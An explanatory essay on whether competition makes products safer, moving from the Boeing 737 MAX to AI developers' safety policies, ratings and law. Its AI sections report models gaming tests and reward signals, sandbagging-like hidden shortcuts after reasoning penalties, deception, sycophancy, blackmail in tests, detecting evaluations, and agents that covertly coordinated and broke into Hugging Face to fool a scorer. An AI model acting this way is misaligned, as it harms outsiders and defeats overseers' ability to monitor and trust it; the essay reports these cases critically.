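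The 737 dated from the 1960s, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Updating an old design is normal and can be safe, since much of the design has been proven in service. It also saves money on training. Boeing told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need time in a simulator before flying the MAX, and agreed to give Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did.

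The promise made simulator training, a safety measure, a commercial disadvantage. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, w was negative for this training because airlines would pay to avoid it. Anything that made the MAX feel different to a pilot, or that needed explaining, put the sale at risk.

### The software and the two crashes

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. When the aircraft's nose was pointing steeply upwards, the engine housings produced extra lift that tended to push it up further, and the pilot's controls did not resist as firmly as the rules required.

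Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The pilot could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

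The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed the system for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later made it more powerful so it would also work at low speed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic.

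The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the more powerful version of MCAS, and it agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manuals. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors later alleged that Boeing had deceived the regulators about the system.

In October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly counteracted it, but the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had struggled with the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Their notes for the mechanics left out some of the most important details, and a fuller report might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

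Regulators and Boeing then had almost five months to act. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

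### Which safeguards failed

The FAA has long allowed some employees of manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it cannot hire enough specialists. At Boeing, these employees were checking their own employer's work while it hurried to catch up with Airbus, and the FAA had left much of the assessment of MCAS to them. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists such conflicts of interest among the main factors identified by a congressional investigation, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the investigation's report, but they blamed the FAA as well as Boeing.

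| Safeguard | US airlines after 1978 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping safety out of the sales contest | Airlines competed on fares and later pooled safety data | Boeing sold the aircraft partly on how little training it needed |
| Outside checks | FAA inspectors, though too few in the early 1980s | Boeing's employees did much of the checking for the FAA |
| Information for users | Airlines and crews shared reports of problems | Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS |
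| Protection against a single fault | Backup systems and trained crews | One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS |
| Action after a warning | Joint projects based on past accidents | The aircraft stayed in service after the first crash |

Airlines did not prevent any of this. They could not object to software they had not heard of, and many of them wanted the short training course that made Boeing reluctant to draw attention to the software. One might have expected this market to work well because aircraft manufacturers sell to airlines, which, as Rose pointed out in 1991, are much better informed than passengers.

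The industry could not catch the problem early through cooperation either. CAST and ASIAS, in which Boeing took part, rely on data from flights that have already happened. No such data existed while the MAX was being designed, and both crashes involved foreign airlines. Because the airlines were foreign, the 346 deaths also do not appear in the accident record of US airlines, even though an American company designed the aircraft and an American regulator approved it.

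Competition explains Boeing's hurry better than its mistakes. Airbus faced the same competition and also put new engines on an older design, but it had no comparable disaster, partly because its aircraft sits higher off the ground. Using one sensor saved Boeing little on equipment, since the second was already on board and the eventual fix was to compare the two. Boeing was avoiding the cost labeled d in the rule, which is the sales it would lose if regulators demanded more training or the project ran late. A regulator fully informed about MCAS could have insisted on both changes before the first delivery.

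### The consequences up to 2026

Regulators elsewhere stopped relying on the FAA's judgement. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA was the last to halt MAX flights in March 2019, and that Europe and Canada began their own reviews. Usually one country's regulator leads the certification of a new aircraft and others largely accept the result. The head of the world's airline association defended that arrangement and urged regulators not to compete over new safety rules. The arrangement avoids duplicated work, but it also let one agency's mistake spread around the world.

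The MAX did not fly passengers in the United States again until December 2020. By then Boeing had changed the software so that it compared both sensors and could act only once each time they showed a steep angle. Pilots had to train in a simulator after all. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who approve designs and required manufacturers to disclose systems such as MCAS.

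Even costs on that scale did not fix Boeing's quality problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the next month the FAA (2024) told airline chiefs that it had increased its oversight of Boeing and its suppliers.

The criminal case ended without a trial. Boeing had settled the fraud charge in January 2021 for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the terms, and a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge under a new deal that required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion. The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor, so the company again has a say in who checks its work. The Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected a challenge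 by victims' families in March, and the families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

Civil suits against Boeing and its leaders have had mixed results. In August 2026, Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer. The same month, a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the failures behind the 2024 blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

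Airlines kept buying the aircraft. Airways' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays* reports that customers had ordered 1,555 of the MAX 10, the largest version, by the time the FAA certified it in October 2026. These orders may reflect a lack of alternatives more than forgiveness, since Airbus is the only other large supplier and has a waiting list of several years.

Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10 has an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing, and that its approval triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Congress set those requirements in 2022 in return for exempting the last MAX models from a stricter rule on cockpit alerts. Boeing had lobbied for the exemption, partly because new alerts would have made the MAX 10 different from the other versions and required more pilot training.

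## Whether the AI market rewards safer developers

Carmakers competed on crash protection once buyers wanted it and could compare it. A business that pays to use an AI model also wants some kinds of safety and can judge them fairly well. If the model invents facts, leaks data or gives bad advice, the business soon hears about it from its customers.

Buyers can judge a model's catastrophic risk much less easily than its reliability. A company could use a model for years without learning whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The company would also have little reason to pay for protection against that, because even if its managers dread a pandemic, changing suppliers would barely alter their own chance of dying in one. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, v (the share of buyers who can see a safety measure) and w (what those buyers would pay for it) are both fairly high for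 reliability and close to zero for catastrophic risk. Developers could therefore compete hard to make models reliable and still do little about the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

### What customers reward

User complaints can make a developer act quickly. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes what happened when customers complained that a model was untrustworthy. OpenAI's chief executive announced on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some of them that day. Adler expected that once one company solved the problem, its rivals would have to solve it too. But the quick fixes may have been incomplete. About a week later, Adler tested ChatGPT for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and called the results "extremely weird".

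It is harder to tell whether businesses pay more for a safer model. Car researchers can compare sales of cars with different safety ratings, but nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI. Anthropic would have good reason to publicise evidence that safety sells. Yet when Anthropic (2026) reviewed what its main safety policy had achieved in two and a half years, it listed better safeguards, imitation by rivals and influence on legislation, and did not mention extra customers or revenue. Because the policy deals with catastrophic risk, the omission fits the expectation that customers won't pay to reduce that risk, but it doesn't show whether they pay for reliability.

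Some customers want fewer restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these policies and began to seek defence work. Not everyone thinks that military use makes AI more dangerous, and Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Still, the reversal suggests that a rich enough customer can persuade developers to relax their own rules, much as drivers favoured emissions testers who would pass their cars.

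### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

Firms that build products on someone else's AI model bear part of the cost when it makes mistakes, so they may pay its developer to make it safer. Tsoy modelled this with one provider that sells access to several competing firms. They could be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The model has four stages:

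1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone anticipates the later stages, so the provider chooses its training with the fees in mind. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

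c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the provider pays for, and k is the number the firm pays for. Even perfect training would leave an accident cost of a, and b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. A higher β means extra examples reduce those costs faster. The value of ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples carry over to the firm's own work.

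Suppose β and ρ are both 0.5. Then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own, and the firm would need 400 in total instead of 100 to halve its preventable accident costs. The great advantage of the provider's examples is that they help every firm at once.

Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which is worth more to that firm than to the industry as a whole. For five firms whose products are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), with β still at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 1.8 times as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

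More competitors do not necessarily make products safer, however. With the same numbers, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's safety training by about 22 percent. Each firm sells less when it has more rivals, so it gains less from reducing the cost of each sale. Competition can therefore make firms spend more on safety training than the industry as a whole would prefer, but less than they would with fewer rivals.

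The provider may spend too little on safety training because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it gets half the benefit and ρ is 0.5, it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, at least while the firms also do some of their own. The firms make up the shortfall, so their products are just as safe, but at a higher cost. They would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations over fees don't lead to that deal.

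Most arguments about a race in frontier AI concern competition between providers. In Tsoy's model, adding rival providers lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, as long as switching between providers is costly enough that they can still make a profit. This doesn't support the hope that competition among frontier developers makes their models safer. It is also only weak evidence against a race to the bottom, because Tsoy's model has no reward for finishing first and so leaves out what developers lose by delay.

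Firms can also avoid paying a provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Tsoy expects the resulting products to be less safe in general because they lack the provider's extra training. In Tsoy's model, a legal safety minimum never reduces safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms.

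Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The formula describes frequent, fairly small accidents that cost the firms money and become steadily rarer with more training. A catastrophe might come without many smaller accidents to learn from, and most of the harm would fall on people who had never dealt with the firms. The model gives good reason to think businesses will pay for chatbots that give better advice, but it doesn't show that they will pay to prevent a pandemic.

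### Alignment scores since 2025

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. As evidence, he cites scores for misaligned behaviour, which fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The scores come from Petri, an automated testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One AI model, the auditor, holds realistic multi-turn conversations with the model being tested and tries to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour. Another model then scores the transcript, and lower scores are better. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, scored just under 0.04 for sycophancy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored about 0.007. Sonnet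 4.5 also scored about 0.002 for encouraging users' delusions, and Opus 3's score was more than ten times as high.

Anthropic built the test, Petri, and its own Sonnet 4.5, then its newest model, got the best overall score, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly, it says, so that people will see the results as neutral. The move should make later scores more credible, but Rinehart's evidence predates it.

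Later results are mixed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January and made the tests harder for models to recognise. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in that round, and xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more than usual. Anthropic later used Petri to simulate AI agents at work. It reported substantial progress on an older test in which models had resorted to blackmail, but also worrying behaviour in new situations.

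The improvement is probably real, but it is hard to know how much competition contributed. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, saying that automated auditing gave researchers an alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning a number they could improve step by step. A better measuring tool could have led to the improvement even without rivals. Rinehart also concedes that xAI is "a different story altogether", although it faces much the same competition as the other developers.

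Some of the progress may also have been the repair of faults introduced by rushed development. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, had serious faults. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were prone to deception. Companies were competing to use this kind of training. If competition sped up both the faults and their repair, crediting it with the fall in the score after the faults appeared overstates how much it improved safety.

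Competition may even favour models that are good at looking successful. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that much of the remaining misbehaviour comes from models pursuing apparent success at a task. It attributes this to poor incentives in training and does not suggest that the models are plotting sabotage. A customer who can check whether a job looks finished, but not whether the work is sound, would have trouble telling such a model from a better one.

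Rinehart accepts that nobody can be sure the trend will continue as models become more capable. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) draws a less reassuring conclusion from similar evidence. It argues that more capable models are also better aligned, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the stakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

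### Anthropic's race to the top

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. Such frameworks set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons. The company hoped to raise the industry's standards by putting pressure on rivals to adopt similar policies, and it hoped these would later shape the law.

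This partly worked. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies added filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic is describing its own success, but the other companies' frameworks exist and most came later. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks. Rivals also criticise one another's work. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for instance, has publicly criticised Anthropic's tests of whether its models are dangerously skilled at AI research.

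The pressure was weaker on companies further from the lead. Adler points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. In June 2026, almost three years after the first policy, four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) still had no full one. Adler's main objection is that a race to the top can give every developer a reason to be safer without ensuring that any of them is safe enough. One careless developer could cause a catastrophe however well the others behave, so he wants minimum practices for all developers.

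It is also unclear how much of the imitation was driven by competition for customers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so these later changes can't count as evidence that the market rewards safety. Voluntary frameworks may have helped bring about the laws behind those deadlines, as Volvo's research may have helped bring about seat-belt rules.

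### The promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and adequate safeguards were not ready. Such a pause could have been very expensive. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

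Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, so it could not make a strong public case for action. Governments had acted slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

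Anthropic also cited competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that a company statement cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, argues that if the company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, and that the world might end up less safe.

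Anthropic's argument goes further than Gan's model of competing labs, in which a lab that slows down alone still reduces the total risk because its rivals also slow down, though by less. The argument holds only if losing Anthropic's influence and research would do more harm than that reduction would do good. This may be true, but Anthropic is a poor judge of it because the same argument would justify continuing to sell its products.

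The new policy replaced the promise with commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments refer to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
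| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a comfortable lead or if all its close rivals are being careful too. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, these are mainly cases where d, the sales lost to delay, is small. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if several companies are level and one of them is careless, which is when the race to the bottom is most dangerous. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases as well.

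It can make sense for a company to promise to match the safeguards of careful rivals. The promise gives rivals a reason to be careful, and the company avoids putting itself at a disadvantage for no benefit. But this works only if companies can verify one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its rivals are being careful.

The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies made their pledges depend on competitors. One reviewer for the index called this "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

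Critics were particularly harsh on Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reports that many informed outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from AI developers are worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals did not adopt similar ones. But a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive gives outsiders little protection.

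In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By the center's own count, more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what a safe company would do. The statement doesn't conflict with Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index, because the highest-ranked company in a weak group can still be unsafe.

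These changes are good evidence that competition can weaken safety promises, but evidence that it has made models more dangerous is harder to find. Anthropic wrote in April that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise that might have required it to stop, but it kept its existing safeguards against biological weapons, which it had been able to add at reasonable cost.

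### The AI Safety Index

Published safety ratings could in principle do for AI what crash ratings did for cars. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has published the best-known index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, each choosing how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

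The Future of Life Institute gave these results:

| Company | Overall | Previous grade (Winter 2025) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− | D− | F |
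| xAI | F | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not rated | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans for preventing the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a very powerful AI. Seven of the nine companies did better on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. One would expect this pattern if customers reward only the safety they experience directly. The reviewers may also have judged existential safety more strictly, and nobody yet knows what an adequate plan for it looks like.

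The index scores companies rather than individual models. Ten indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety, though the reviewers may not weight the two topics in that proportion. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out to business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A company using the index to choose between two chatbots would learn more about the developers than about the products.

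The grades show little sign yet of changing what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines gave it another reason to publish one. Anthropic kept the same overall grade after dropping its promise to pause. The reviewers objected to the change, and the institute recommends reversing it, but a customer who looked only at the overall grade would see no penalty. Nobody seems to have measured whether any grade has affected sales.

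### AI tests compared with crash tests

Crash ratings are persuasive because independent testers can repeat the test and researchers can compare the scores with injuries on the road. AI ratings are much weaker on both counts.

| | Crash tests | AI Safety Index | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | A model of car | A company | An AI model |
| Repeatability | Fixed speed, barrier and dummies | Judgement of seven experts | Set scenarios, but an AI improvises the conversation and another judges it |
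| Independence | Testers usually buy the cars themselves | Outside experts, partly using companies' own documents and answers | Developed by Anthropic, later by a non-profit |
| Link to real harm | Fewer deaths and serious injuries in better-rated cars | Not established | Not established |

A grade can depend on one reviewer's judgement. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had marked it a third of a grade higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. Crash ratings also have thresholds, but testers can check a result by repeating the crash with another car of the same model.

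The index is independent of the companies, but some of the people involved have strong views about AI policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. The insurers who fund IIHS also have an interest in safer cars, but that doesn't make its crash measurements wrong. Such views and interests matter more in a rating built on expert opinion, because a sceptical reader has no measurement to check the rating against.

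The link to real harm is the most serious gap. Researchers could test crash ratings because thousands of people die on the roads every year. There is no comparable data on catastrophes caused by frontier AI, and a statistical study would require many of them. Tests can still examine whether a model has a dangerous ability, but Anthropic found even that difficult for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time a large laboratory trial finished, and its results were still ambiguous. Here v is low even for the developer.

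AI models can also detect when they are being tested. Anthropic noticed this with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced remarks about being tested more often than the previous version did. According to a report by The Decoder that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried in December 2026, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A good score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test. More realistic tests help, but testers have to keep improving them as models get better at detecting them.

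Training a model to score better on a problem can make the problem worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Google reported that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone judging the model by its written reasoning. But the share it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

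This was one training run, and Google reported it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It still suggests a danger in rewarding developers for good scores. Carmakers that designed for one IIHS test left some weaknesses in place. In Google's run, behaviour that people could not see increased after training put pressure on the behaviour they could see.

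## Law, liability and harm to outsiders in AI

Customers give AI developers little reason to guard against the worst risks, so most of the pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere. Cars and airlines became safer partly through minimum legal safety standards, courts, independent investigators and cooperation between rivals. By late 2026, AI had an early version of each, and a serious accident had begun to test them.

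### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not buying the AI that attacked it, though OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. An agent solves one by breaking into a target program and retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the problems were impossible, which their designers had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what followed:

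1. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest.
2. Agents stuck on impossible problems noticed that the shared system from which they installed software also showed them other agents' activity. By creating folders in it, they turned it into a message board.
3. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any problem. But they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained it.
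4. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI did not notice its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

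The damage was modest. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But buyers could not have prevented it by choosing a safer product, because one of the models was an internal prototype that was not for sale. Cars can also harm outsiders, such as pedestrians, but they at least have to meet standards before they are sold.

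Hugging Face also knew within days who had attacked it, which many victims of AI never will. Someone who loses their savings to a scam, for example, is unlikely to find out which model wrote the messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is remain limited. The report also covers effects on jobs and people's autonomy, which could be spread over millions of people and take years to show.

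Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Pedestrian deaths are much easier to count than AI's harms to outsiders, yet the US crash-test programme took almost half a century to publish a pedestrian result.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

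| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer writes and publishes its own | Developer writes and publishes its own | Developer writes its own and may publish a shortened version |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
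| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Not required by the Act itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The details of the state laws come mainly from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that applies from 2027 and, unlike the other two, requires outside audits.

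A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The European fines are large enough to worry even the biggest developers, and the Commission also has stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale.

A federal crash test sets a level of protection that every car must reach, whereas these state laws mostly require a developer to decide what is safe enough, write it down and keep to it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror what the industry was already doing. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill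 in the comparison includes that requirement.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow and that disclosure holds developers to their commitments. That is a gain, since a company that quietly ignores its own framework now risks a fine. But a company can still rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change, so Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause in the same way under these laws. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, the laws raise L, the penalties a firm expects, when it breaks a promise. They do little to reduce d, the sales lost to delay, because a rival may have promised less.

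The thresholds for harm are also high. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused far less harm than that, but it might still be reportable because the state laws also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring.

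Enforcement has barely begun. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA had far more airline inspectors than that even in the early 1980s, when it was badly short of them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). New York's attorney general set up a unit the same month to enforce the state's law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

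The United States has no federal equivalent. A June 2026 White House order lets developers submit models for testing before release but does not require it. A bipartisan draft bill would require audits every six months by a licensed outside body and bar states from regulating model development for three years. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November 2026 elections might be remote.

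### Lawsuits

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, under two laws that are not specific to AI. One prohibits unfair business practices and the other prohibits public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Nuisance law fits this kind of case because the injured people need not have bought anything. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices.

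OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes the company as saying that it has published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards. Both sides may be right, since a race to the bottom would produce an industry-wide problem, but that would not excuse poor monitoring by any one company.

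Each of the two defendants faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total up to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it works, which could cost far more.

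When Florida sued OpenAI in June, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. Florida's suit includes a claim of strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability may make executives more careful than a fine that shareholders pay. None of these suits has yet established what an AI developer must pay for harm to an outsider.

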